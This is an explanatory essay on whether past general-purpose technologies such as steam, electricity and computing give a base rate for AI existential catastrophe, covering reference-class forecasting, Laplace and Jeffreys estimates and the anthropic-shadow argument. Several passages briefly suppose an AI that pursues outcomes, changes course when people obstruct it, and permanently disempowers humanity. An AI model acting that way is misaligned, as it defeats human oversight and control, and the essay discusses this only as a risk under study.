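# General-Purpose Technologies as a Reference Class for AI Catastrophe Risk

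## The argument from past general-purpose technologies

General-purpose technologies are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions. Economists usually name the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet. *AI and the Economy* (2026) puts AI in the same group. All the earlier technologies changed how people work, and several changed how they fight. None of them caused human extinction or ended human control over the future, and some writers conclude that AI probably will not do so either. Others think the risk is very high. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%.

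The reassuring argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. No earlier general-purpose technology caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.
3. So the chance that AI causes one is low, unless something sets AI apart from the earlier technologies.

Someone can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because the argument is inductive. It assumes that AI resembles electricity or the internet in the respects that bear on catastrophe. The "unless" clause makes that assumption explicit, and it means that anyone who thinks AI is far more dangerous than its predecessors has the burden of saying what the difference is.

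Versions of the argument differ in which cases they count. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) summarises the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as placing AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. The economist Bryan Caplan counts more widely. His Bet On It post *Morbid Thinking* lists nightmares that people have attached to industrialisation, population growth, nuclear physics, immigration and computers (including hostile AI), and advises starting from the fact that disasters are rare. In an earlier Econlib post, *Outside First* (2015), he says that he scoffs at any forecast of a specific major disaster because almost all such forecasts fail. That argument relies on the record of predictions rather than technologies, but the reasoning has the same form. Alexander summarises the technological version in order to attack it,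 saying that none of a hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, so the rate is about 0%.

### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to forecast it. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to explain both with an example from the 1970s, when he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. *Beware the 'inside view'* recounts that after about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the team would need to submit a finished draft. The guesses clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox, whose own guess had been as optimistic as the others, recalled that about 40% of them never finished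 and the rest took seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight years.

The similar teams are the reference class, and 40% is the base rate of failure. Kahneman uses "baseline prediction" for the forecast a forecaster would make knowing only the reference class. The forecaster starts from this anchor and adjusts it for whatever else he knows about the case. Fox's remark that the team was a little below average is grounds for adjustment, and so is any reason to think AI differs from electricity.

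Kahneman called forecasting from the details of one's own case the inside view, and forecasting from a class of similar cases the outside view. He and Dan Lovallo argued for the outside view in their 1993 article *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, on the grounds that people tend to treat their problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. The textbook project shows why this makes forecasts less accurate. Nobody on the team could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that would slow the work, but similar troubles had slowed the other teams, so their completion times already included those delays.

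The textbook team erred by being too optimistic. Caplan extends the lesson to fear, arguing that an engaging story of disaster is easy to construct and shows little about how probable the disaster is. His extension is reasonable, but the textbook case is not evidence for it.

Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner supply broader support in their book *Superforecasting*, which draws on the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by the American intelligence community. They report that the best forecasters usually take the outside view, starting from a base rate and then adjusting. These forecasters do this even for events that look unprecedented, since uniqueness is a matter of degree, according to Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that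 the project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and by 78% in its second. It is hard to tell how much of this the outside view explains, because the project's randomised trial tested a one-hour training module that also taught probabilistic reasoning and the avoidance of biases. The tournament's questions were also resolved while the organisers were still scoring forecasts, which cannot happen with a question about human extinction.

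Planners have also adopted the method. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association recommending it in 2005, particularly for non-routine projects, and *The outside view* cites its use for the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail. Forecasters typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, and a planner who knows this can correct for it. That correction is based on many finished projects with measured results, whereas the argument about AI is based on a much shorter list, five technologies if one takes the usual examples, and concerns an outcome that never occurred with any of them.

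A record without the event can still put a rough upper limit on its probability. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a discussion of Tetlock and Gardner's book, Alexander gives the example of a forecaster estimating the chance of a war between North and South Korea. The forecaster might note that the two had not fought for about five decades, so the chance per decade should not be more than about 20%. That limit is well above zero. By the same reasoning, five technologies without an extinction do not justify the figure of 0% that Alexander attributes to his opponents.

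### Which outcomes the record excludes

People who say that no technology has yet caused a catastrophe may have different outcomes in mind, and the claim is much easier to defend for some outcomes than for others.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future while people go on living. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, also combines the two, asking for the probability of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some definitions are wider. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's wording, which covers risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This would also include a collapse from which people never recovered.

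Extinction and disempowerment deserve separate estimates even though one term covers both. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which Freitas-Groff describes as a rough exercise, draws priors for superhuman AI from many reference classes. Its averages are roughly 0.03% to 4% for human extinction by 2070, and 16% to 26% for the share of humanity's present resources that such an AI would control. The second quantity is not quite disempowerment, since he notes that AI control could in theory turn out well for people, but the gap is wide enough that readers can infer little about disempowerment from a low extinction estimate.

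The second premise is true for both halves of existential catastrophe, because humans still exist and have not lost control of their future to any technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees about the past. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn white balls (beneficial inventions) and many grey ones, but so far no black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom has argued that humanity might draw one in the future.

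Bostrom acknowledges that some civilisations were destroyed by inventions made elsewhere. He suggests that European ocean travel and military technology could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The premise still holds for humanity as a whole, but many peoples did lose control of their future to better-equipped outsiders, and anyone forecasting for a single country or class of people would have to count those cases.

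A mass-casualty event is one that kills at least 1% of the world's people within ten years, or about 80 million people today. This threshold is a convention, and other writers use different ones. Bostrom's "civilizational devastation" requires the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. The choice of threshold affects which events count, since the Second World War killed more than 1% of the world's people but far fewer than 15%.

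Catastrophes clearly happened in the age of general-purpose technologies, but people dispute whether the technologies caused them. Governments chose to fight wars in which armies moved by rail, coordinated by radio and fired shells filled by the chemical industry. In such a case a technology may have amplified the harm, making it larger or likelier without being its sole cause. Whether past general-purpose technologies have caused catastrophes therefore depends on whether amplification counts as causation. Ord uses a related concept for the largest risks. An existential risk factor may not be an existential risk in itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe likelier or weakens humanity's response to one. A war that drives states towards weapons of mass destruction could be such a factor.

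Slow widespread harm builds up over decades and across many people, often without a single datable event. Examples include coal smoke, lead from petrol and climate change. The causal link to a technology is often clearer in these cases than in war, because the technology emits the pollutants directly. It is difficult to decide how much slow harm amounts to a catastrophe, and whether to weigh it against the technology's benefits.

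The claim that past general-purpose technologies have caused no catastrophe so far is well supported for extinction and disempowerment, but it is historically contested for mass death and slow harm, where proponents need separate evidence.

### Where critics attack

Critics can question which technologies belong on the list, since a list of five inventions and a list of a hundred support different degrees of confidence. They can also accept that AI is a general-purpose technology but object that it belongs to other classes too. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI resembles the Industrial Revolution in how it reorganises economies and nuclear weapons in its worst possible outcomes, so societies should expect to govern its ordinary effects and prepare separately for the extreme ones. Other reference classes give very different estimates. Alexander counts about a dozen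 cases of a more intelligent hominid species wiping out its predecessor, a rate near 100%, while Freitas-Groff, whose measures include the large animals that died out after humans arrived, gets anything from 0 to 67%.

Alexander reports that contributors to LessWrong, an online forum, call such exchanges "reference class tennis", and he thinks they are no easier than arguing about AI directly. He compares the arrival of AI to that of an alien starship a hundred miles long, for which nobody has a base rate. In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman suggested that an expert on the method would advise picking several classes, because the forecast is probably about right if their statistics roughly agree and needs more thought if they diverge. Freitas-Groff replies to the tennis objection that some classes are more plausible than others,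 and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. He also treats base rates as the start of a conversation, whereas the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that people invoke the outside view to end one. Freitas-Groff thinks earlier inventions may be the class that superhuman AI most obviously fits, but he gives that class far less weight than some others because he finds it much less informative.

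Critics can also dispute the counting. Besides disagreeing over wars and pollution, as above, they can question how much the absence of past extinctions shows. Any species that looks back on its own past will find no extinction there, however dangerous that past was. Freitas-Groff makes the related point that, with no observed extinctions, any estimated rate depends heavily on the starting assumption.

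Bostrom further weakens the inference from past technologies by attributing their record to chance, writing that "we have just been lucky." A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and this is a large part of why only a few states have one. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists would have discovered this in the 1930s and could not have undone the discovery. Nuclear fission is not on the economists' usual list of general-purpose technologies, and the thought experiment does not show how likely the bad case was. But it does show that a civilisation can come through a discovery safely for reasons unrelated to its prudence, and counting outcomes does not separate those cases from the ones that people managed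 well.

The remaining objection accepts the reference class and the count but denies that they are evidence about AI. The inference from past to future is safer for natural hazards. Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), reason that nature has not changed much in 10,000 years and did not cause human extinction in that time, so it is unlikely to do so in the next century. They conclude from the same premise that if extinction does occur within a century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause. The inference about nature works because the next century's asteroids and volcanoes will be much like those of the past 10,000 years, an assurance we lack for inventions because each one is by definition new.

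A defender of the argument can answer that electricity was new too, so critics must identify a difference that affects the risk of catastrophe. Thompson describes one possible difference, which is that if AI systems that write code come to build better AI systems, their capabilities could grow in an unprecedented way, whereas cars never redesigned themselves. Another is that an AI system could choose actions to bring about an outcome and change them when people obstruct it. If AI systems have or acquire either property, the base rate from steam engines and computers is still a legitimate starting point for a forecast, but the adjustment to it could be far larger than the base rate itself.

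## Which technologies belong in the class, and whether AI does

The base rate depends on which inventions count as general-purpose technologies, and economists developed the criteria for that to explain growth, not to forecast disasters. The three parts of the usual definition come from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg: pervasiveness (use in most sectors), continuing improvement, and complementary innovation (the prompting of further inventions). *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) restates these criteria and adds that the improvement should keep lowering users' costs.

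### Electricity, criterion by criterion

Jovanovic and Rousseau measured the pervasiveness of electricity by tracking the share of horsepower it supplied in American factories. They date the electric era from 1894, when electricity supplied about 1% of the horsepower in the median industry, to around 1929, when adoption levelled off. By then electricity had spread through all 15 manufacturing sectors in their data, at about the same time in each.

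Electricity also kept improving. Generation began with the magneto and then the dynamo. According to Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Applications and Controversy* (2018), electricity became commercially viable only through the combination of the dynamo, the alternator, the rotary converter and the transformer. Its price also fell, though Jovanovic and Rousseau find that the price of information technology has fallen at least 100 times faster.

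The clearest case of complementary innovation is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a central drive shaft, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand nearest it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of production, which helped make Henry Ford's assembly line possible. Electric motors also led to new household appliances. Lipsey (2007) points out in *Technological Transformation, IPRs and Second Best Theory* that nobody could have turned a carpet sweeper into a vacuum cleaner by attaching a steam engine to it.

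Most technologies meet the criteria to some degree, though few meet them as well as electricity does. Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge this and conclude that general-purpose technologies cannot differ in kind from other technologies. Information technology, their other main case, improved more than electricity and led to more complementary innovation, but it spread less evenly, and some sectors did not adopt it substantially until after 1985. Since membership is a matter of degree, economists have to choose a cut-off.

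### Two technologies or twenty-four

Jovanovic and Rousseau study two technologies and say economists often include steam and internal combustion too. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives seven examples, including the factory system and chemical engineering. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, starting with the domestication of plants.

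Their list is longer partly because they include technologies with a single broad use, such as moving goods or copying text, if most of the economy relies on them. They also replace the three criteria with six. A general-purpose technology must work together with supporting technologies, enable many new technologies, and contribute to some that transform society. It must have no close substitutes and a wide range of applications, and it must start crude and grow more complex.

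The table lists the 24 technologies with dates from Lipsey's 2007 lecture, which show roughly when each came into common use in the West, not when it was invented. An asterisk marks a technology too recent to have much of a record.

| | Technology | Common use in the West |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestication of plants | 9000–8000 BC |
| 2 | Domestication of animals | 8500–7500 BC |
| 3 | Smelting of ore | 8000–7000 BC |
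| 4 | Wheel | 4000–3000 BC |
| 5 | Writing | 3400–3200 BC |
| 6 | Bronze | 2800 BC |
| 7 | Iron | 1200 BC |
| 8 | Water wheel | early medieval period |
| 9 | Three-masted sailing ship | 15th century |
| 10 | Printing | 16th century |
| 11 | Steam engine | late 18th to early 19th century |
| 12 | Factory system | late 18th to early 19th century |
| 13 | Railway | mid 19th century |
| 14 | Iron steamship | mid 19th century |
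| 15 | Internal combustion engine | late 19th century |
| 16 | Electricity (the dynamo) | late 19th century |
| 17 | Motor vehicle | 20th century |
| 18 | Aeroplane | 20th century |
| 19 | Mass production | 20th century |
| 20 | Computer | 20th century |
| 21 | Lean production | 20th century |
| 22 | Internet | 20th century |
| 23 | Biotechnology* | 20th century |
| 24 | Nanotechnology* | 21st century |

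Lipsey wrote in 2007 that nanotechnology had yet to have a noticeable effect, and a review by Bekar and colleagues still described both nanotechnology and biotechnology as emerging. Without these two, the list has 22 members. The internet is a borderline case because it has been in mass use for only about three decades. Lipsey says that he and Carlaw later merged it with the computer into one technology, "programmable computing networks", which would reduce the list to 21. His lecture adds the heavy plough, which he admits lacks multiple uses, because it transformed farming when farming was possibly 95% of the economy.

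A forecaster who treats each row as a separate trial will overstate the evidence, because many rows depend on one another. Railways and iron steamships ran on steam engines, and cars and aeroplanes on internal combustion.

### Doubts about the category

Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, asks why ships and printing presses are on the book's list when the screw, the pulley and the lever are not, since a screw goes into almost any mechanical device and a printing press only reproduces information. He also doubts whether "factory production" is a technique at all. Bekar and colleagues would exclude the screw because it has close substitutes. They put the lever in a separate category, general-purpose principles, which covers ideas such as mechanical advantage and calculus that people use to develop many technologies. Neither reply is unreasonable, but both show how much the list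 depends on its compilers' judgement.

In a 2011 book, the economic historian Alexander Field raised a more basic objection, questioning whether steam, electricity and computing have similar enough histories to belong in one category. Bekar and colleagues reply that every theory suppresses detail, and that the right level of abstraction depends on the question. For example, economists classify very different firms as monopolies because doing so helps to predict prices. Bekar and colleagues justify the category of general-purpose technologies by its usefulness in models of growth.

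That answers Field on growth, but it doesn't help anyone use the category to forecast catastrophes. Its members all spread widely and prompt other inventions, and neither property is much evidence of whether a technology can kill people on a large scale or escape control. The dangers of these technologies may be as distinct as their economic benefits. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* notes that researchers have concentrated on what the technologies share, although each brings a distinct benefit, as steam brought power and the internet brought communication.

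Economists also disagree about whether the category predicts growth. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds that electrification did not bring the general productivity boost that many models assume. Bekar and colleagues accept that a general-purpose technology need not bring such a boost, and define the category by a technology's characteristics instead of its economy-wide effects. Their example is the laser, which is widely used, from hospitals to shops, but caused no upheaval because it fitted into the existing economy.

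Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to test whether electricity belongs in the class. They reported in 2004 that electricity patents drew citations from a narrower range of fields than some other patents did, and concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues object that the inventor of an electrical appliance rarely cites electricity, and that much of the redesign of factories was never patented. They add that historians can prove membership by finding all six characteristics. In their view, failing to find them makes the claim dubious but rarely disproves it, because later research might find what earlier work missed. By this reasoning, the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology is easier to support than to refute.

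### Breadth rather than hazard

None of the criteria concerns danger. Lipsey sorts the members into materials, power, information and communication, transport, and organisation. He has no category for weapons, and neither gunpowder nor nuclear weapons appear in the table. A technology used mainly for killing cannot qualify, however many people it kills, because most of the economy has no use for it, so the list is a poor sample of dangerous inventions.

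Adding gunpowder and nuclear weapons to the class would matter a great deal for estimating the risk of mass death. It would leave the count of human extinctions at zero, though nuclear weapons may yet cause one.

Someone who finds the record reassuring can fairly reply that leaving weapons out is correct, because AI is mainly a tool for work and should be compared with other tools for work. But the tools on the list were not harmless. Lipsey says that bronze shields and spears let a large force surround and destroy a smaller one with few losses of its own. This made empires of many cities possible and, in his account, began an era of "more or less continuous organized warfare". Bekar and colleagues note that three-masted ships were fighting machines as well as freighters, and that they made European colonialism and a trade in slaves from West Africa possible. The list therefore includes technologies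 that amplified violence, though it leaves out those whose main purpose is violence.

Adoption may also filter which technologies join the class. Bekar and colleagues say that a technology with the right potential never joins if nobody can make it efficient enough for wide use, giving hydrogen fuel cells as an example. People probably also limit or abandon technologies whose harms are immediate and obvious. If so, the technologies that spread across the economy will tend to have early harms that people could tolerate. That would be somewhat reassuring about AI products in everyday use, but not about a system that caused a disaster before its release.

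### How well AI fits

Continuing improvement is the easiest criterion for AI to meet. The Economist's *The AI boom* argues that AI meets all three because it is spreading widely, keeps getting better and is used in more and more research and development. But this is a journalist's judgement, and much weaker evidence than the decades of horsepower data that support the case for electricity.

The economic results are less impressive so far. The IMF (2025) described AI's contribution to productivity as modest and its practical use as at an early stage. In May 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, Thompson noted that GDP growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not yet do any job from 2022 end to end without supervision. These results don't disqualify AI as a general-purpose technology, because American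 productivity growth also slowed when electricity arrived in the 1890s and began to recover only after 1915, as central power grids and machines with their own motors spread. But the delay is not evidence that AI will follow electricity, since a technology that was going to disappoint would look the same at this stage.

Of the six characteristics that Bekar and colleagues require of a general-purpose technology, having no close substitutes is the hardest for AI to meet. They test electricity for this by imagining that it disappears. Semaphore and fast mail could stand in for the telephone, but nothing could replace the computer. If AI disappeared today, people could go back to doing most of its work themselves, though perhaps not all of it. By this test, AI is probably still becoming a general-purpose technology. The computer was at the same stage at some point between 1950, when Bekar and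 colleagues say it clearly did not qualify, and 1990, when they say it clearly did.

AI could be a distinct general-purpose technology, as *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) suggests. But if computers and the internet form a single technology, as Lipsey came to think, AI could be its latest stage rather than a separate member of the class. Computing would then be an unfinished case, and the absence of a catastrophe so far would be weaker evidence about its eventual outcome.

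### AI as a method of invention

Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern have argued that AI is a new method of invention. It can also be a general-purpose technology. Kishtainy says that such technologies often involve a new method of invention, and Jovanovic and Rousseau point out that complementary innovation is in a sense a form of pervasiveness, because the technology spreads to the part of the economy that invents things. For example, the same AI system might draft letters for an office and suggest compounds to a chemist.

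The two descriptions point to different risks. If AI matters mainly as a tool in general use, past general-purpose technologies are a reasonable first guide, because most of AI's harms will come through that use, one sector at a time. Factories took about 35 years to electrify after 1894. AI could spread much faster, but regulators would still see harms in some sectors before others.

If AI matters mainly as a method of invention, the danger depends on what people invent with it, which might include weapons. The list excludes weapons, even nuclear weapons, whose makers depended on electricity and other technologies in the table. A single laboratory could be enough to use AI to invent a weapon, so this could happen before AI spreads through the economy. A record of what happened when technologies came into common use is therefore a much weaker guide to this kind of risk.

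Thompson describes another way AI differs from earlier technologies, which is that people might use it to invent better AI. He reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will reach this point by 2028, though that is one insider's estimate. This kind of feedback is not entirely new. Bekar and colleagues point out that engineers use computers to develop new chips, which then go into better computers, but people still do much of the inventing in that loop.

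## Calculating a catastrophe rate from a record without catastrophes

Dividing the number of existential catastrophes by the number of general-purpose technologies gives zero for every published list. Alexander attributes this 0% estimate to his opponents, and it is a poor one when the list is short. As Cut the Knot's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out, the same division after a few failed trials would imply that success was impossible. Statisticians have better ways to estimate a probability from a run of zeros, and three of them need only a little algebra.

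### Three formulas

If each technology independently has the same probability p of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance that n technologies all cause none is (1 − p)^n. With p at 10%, that chance is 73% for three technologies but only 8% for 24. A record without catastrophes is therefore evidence against high values of p, and the evidence is stronger when the record covers more technologies.

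The oldest method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. He treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing any cases. Statisticians call a starting assumption of this kind a prior. To bring in the record, one weights each value of p by (1 − p)^n, the probability it gives to what actually happened, and takes the average:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

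Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Zabell (1989) gives the general form, in which, after r events in m trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is (r + 1)/(m + 2). With no events, this reduces to the same result, 1/(m + 2).

The second method uses a prior proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and near 1. It gives a 6.4% chance that p is below 1%, compared with 1% under Laplace's prior. The Jeffreys prior is attractive because it gives the same answer whether one works with probabilities or with odds. Averaging in the same way as before gives 0.5/(n + 1). Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary safe technology to the real cases, and the Jeffreys rule is equivalent to adding half of each.

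The third method needs no prior. It sets (1 − p)^n, the probability of a clean record, equal to 0.05 and solves for p, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If p were any higher, a record of that length would have less than a 5% chance of being clean. This value is a 95% upper bound on p, not an estimate of it. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being lower, because that claim would require a prior.

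| Number of technologies (n) | Laplace, 1/(n + 2) | Jeffreys, 0.5/(n + 1) | 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 12.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 26% |
| 24 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 11.7% |

A list of three might include steam, electricity and computing. The longest list that economists have published has 24 entries. Alexander's hundred inventions would give 1.0%, 0.5% and 3.0%.

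Every row of the table uses the same historical fact, that no existential catastrophe happened, so the estimates differ only because of the choice of list and prior. A forecaster who moves from the shortest list to the longest cuts Laplace's estimate to a fifth without learning anything new about any technology. Switching from Laplace's prior to the Jeffreys prior then cuts the estimate by nearly half.

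A long record without catastrophes is still evidence against a high catastrophe rate. If each general-purpose technology had an independent 30% chance of ending human history, the chance of getting through 24 of them without a catastrophe would be about 1 in 5,000. With only three technologies, it would be about 1 in 3.

### How much depends on the prior

With no cases (n = 0), both priors put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* says this is why Laplace's rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, and recommends choosing a lower starting figure from other reference classes or common sense. Few people would say that domesticating plants had a 50% chance of ending humanity, but every number in the first two columns of the table is calculated from that 50% starting figure.

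A forecaster who chooses a lower starting figure also has to decide how much weight to give it against the record. Suppose she starts at 1%. If she gives that figure the same weight as having already seen one catastrophe in 100 cases, 24 clean cases lower it only to 1/124, or 0.8%. If she gives it the weight of a hundredth of a catastrophe in a single case, they lower it to 0.01/25, or 0.04%. The two results differ by a factor of twenty, even though they start from the same figure and use the same record.

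Laplace's prior also gives too little weight to probabilities near zero. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that the prior treats p as equally likely to fall between 0 and 0.0001 as between 0.3456 and 0.3457. The first range should get more weight, because many processes succeed only in rare edge cases.

A catastrophe rate of exactly zero may deserve extra prior weight. Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise, assuming the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, and calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that it would rise the next day. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that even in his time, "the sun always rises" was a more likely hypothesis than any particular frequency between 0 and 1. The corresponding hypothesis here is that general-purpose technologies cannot cause an existential catastrophe. If a forecaster gives that hypothesis a 50% chance and spreads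 the other 50% evenly over all possible rates, as Laplace did, then after 24 technologies without a catastrophe, the chance that such technologies can cause one falls to 1/26. If they can, Laplace's rule gives a 1/26 chance that the next one will. Multiplying the two gives about 0.15%, compared with 3.8% from Laplace's rule alone.

Someone reassured by the record will find this prior natural, because it is hard to describe how the dynamo or the factory system could have killed everyone, however badly people used them. A critic will answer that the prior assumes half of what the argument is supposed to establish, since AI raises the question of whether a general-purpose technology can cause an existential catastrophe. Both of their priors fit the record, so we cannot use it to choose between them.

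### Freitas-Groff's estimate

In 2023 Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys formula to a different class, past inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out each one for which he could construct a story of an extinction-like catastrophe. He counted the cases in three ways. First he counted every threatening invention, and then he counted each fairly distinct category of them once. For the third count, he estimated how many past technologies would have seemed threatening to him, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that attract plausible claims of extinction risk.

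He gives the resulting probabilities. Solving his formula for the number of cases, n, yields n = 1/(2x) − 1, where x is the estimated probability.

| What counts as a case | Implied number of cases | Chance of extinction within 50 years | 99th-percentile rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | about 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Each category of threatening inventions | about 9 | 5.0% | 40.1% |
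| Past technologies that would have seemed threatening, judged by today's share | about 7 | 6.33% | 48.7% |

The 99th-percentile rates come from the upper-bound formula with 0.01 in place of 0.05. At any higher rate, the chance of a record with no catastrophes would be less than 1%.

The first two rows describe the same inventions. Grouping them into categories multiplies the estimate by about eight, and nothing in the history of the inventions shows which grouping is right. His weighted average of the three estimates is 3.9%, or 2.8% using a geometric mean, but he chose the weights by judgement too.

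He also calculated the chance of extinction within ten years of an invention, which is slightly lower, from 0.54% to 5.9%. The formula is the same and does not include time, so the ten-year figures are lower because they use more cases (about 91, 10 and 7.5). Presumably, more inventions have a ten-year history than a fifty-year one.

Freitas-Groff thinks these figures may be an upper bound, and is more confident that the 99th-percentile rates are. His reasons are that the estimates start from a 50/50 prior and that they leave out everything else we know, such as humans having survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The first reason is good, but the second is weaker, because for nearly all of that time nobody had made any of the threatening inventions. Long survival shows that nature rarely kills off a species like ours, and perhaps that people are hard to wipe out, but it is little evidence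 about inventions that did not yet exist. Even if both reasons are sound, the bound applies to the average threatening invention, so it limits the risk from AI only if AI is no more dangerous than that average.

### Independence, equal hazard and time

The formulas assume that the cases are independent and that each carries the same hazard, but the history of technology fits neither assumption well.

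The cases are not independent, because many general-purpose technologies grew out of others, as railways did out of steam engines. Nobody knows how many independent cases there are, but counting only Lipsey's five kinds of technology would raise the Jeffreys estimate from 2.0% to 8.3% and the upper bound from 11.7% to 45%.

Unequal hazards are a bigger problem. If technologies differ in how dangerous they are, the formulas estimate an average over the class, which may be far from the figure for any one member. Suppose that 20 of the 24 technologies could not have killed everyone and that the other four could. The 20 safe ones provide no evidence about the dangerous ones, so the relevant list has four members, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 10%. Freitas-Groff's approach avoids some of this problem by leaving out harmless inventions, but two of his three counts have fewer than ten cases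 as a result. Forecasters have to trade the number of cases against their similarity, and there is no formula for the best compromise.

The same difficulty arises with AI's own record. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the deaths that AI systems have caused so far. That method would probably yield a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about. None of these formulas shows how far to discount the record of earlier technologies because AI differs from them.

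Steam engines have had two centuries to cause a catastrophe and the internet has had three decades of mass use, but each counts as one case. A forecaster might prefer to count years instead. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explain that applying Laplace's rule naively to events spread over time causes problems, and they propose a correction. When no event has occurred in T years, their corrected rule puts the chance of one in the next m years at m/(m + T). The ordinary rule gives almost the same answer if one divides time into short enough units, as the blog Entropic Thoughts recommends. For example, after 200 years without a catastrophe, the ordinary rule puts the chance of one in the next 50 years at 17% if the unit is fifty years and 19.9% if it is one year, while the corrected rule gives 20%.

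Counting years removes the argument over which technologies belong on the list, but replaces it with an argument over when to start the clock:

- From the spread of steam power, about 200 years ago, the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next fifty years is 20%.
- From the beginning of farming, about 10,000 years ago, it is 0.5%.
- From the origin of our species, about 200,000 years ago, it is 0.025%.

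The first figure is high only because two centuries is a short record without a catastrophe. The last is low mainly because it includes a very long period without any of the technologies in question. These figures give the chance of a catastrophe from any source over a period, whereas the count by technology in the table gives the chance that the next technology causes one. Neither method allows for a hazard that changes, and if new technologies now arrive faster than they did in the Bronze Age, a count of years understates the risk.

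### Whether survivors can count extinctions

All of the calculations so far treat the absence of extinctions as an observation like any other, although only survivors can make it.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the past looks safer than it was because only survivors can look back on it. In its simplest model, a disaster such as a supervolcanic eruption happens in some period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. People can look back on the period if there was no disaster, which has probability 1 − P, or if there was one and humanity survived, which has probability PQ. The probability that they find a disaster in their past is therefore PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The real chance was 50%, so survivors who estimated it from their own history would get a figure 5.5 times too low.

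The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. The paper is mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids, and they add that deep history is generally a poor source of information about dangers that people create. But Q would by definition be zero for any technology that caused human extinction. If the argument is right, the 24 clean cases in the table are no evidence about extinction.

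The argument does not apply to existential catastrophes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, because the survivors could notice what had happened. The absence of any such catastrophe in the past would therefore remain ordinary evidence, subject to the problems with the list and the prior.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument fails for extinction as well. He holds that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, and that it does not matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence. The long survival of life is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. Given that survival, the frequency of past disasters does suggest a true rate higher than the observed one, as Ćirković and his co-authors noticed. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel, so the overall evidence supports a rate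 close to the observed one.

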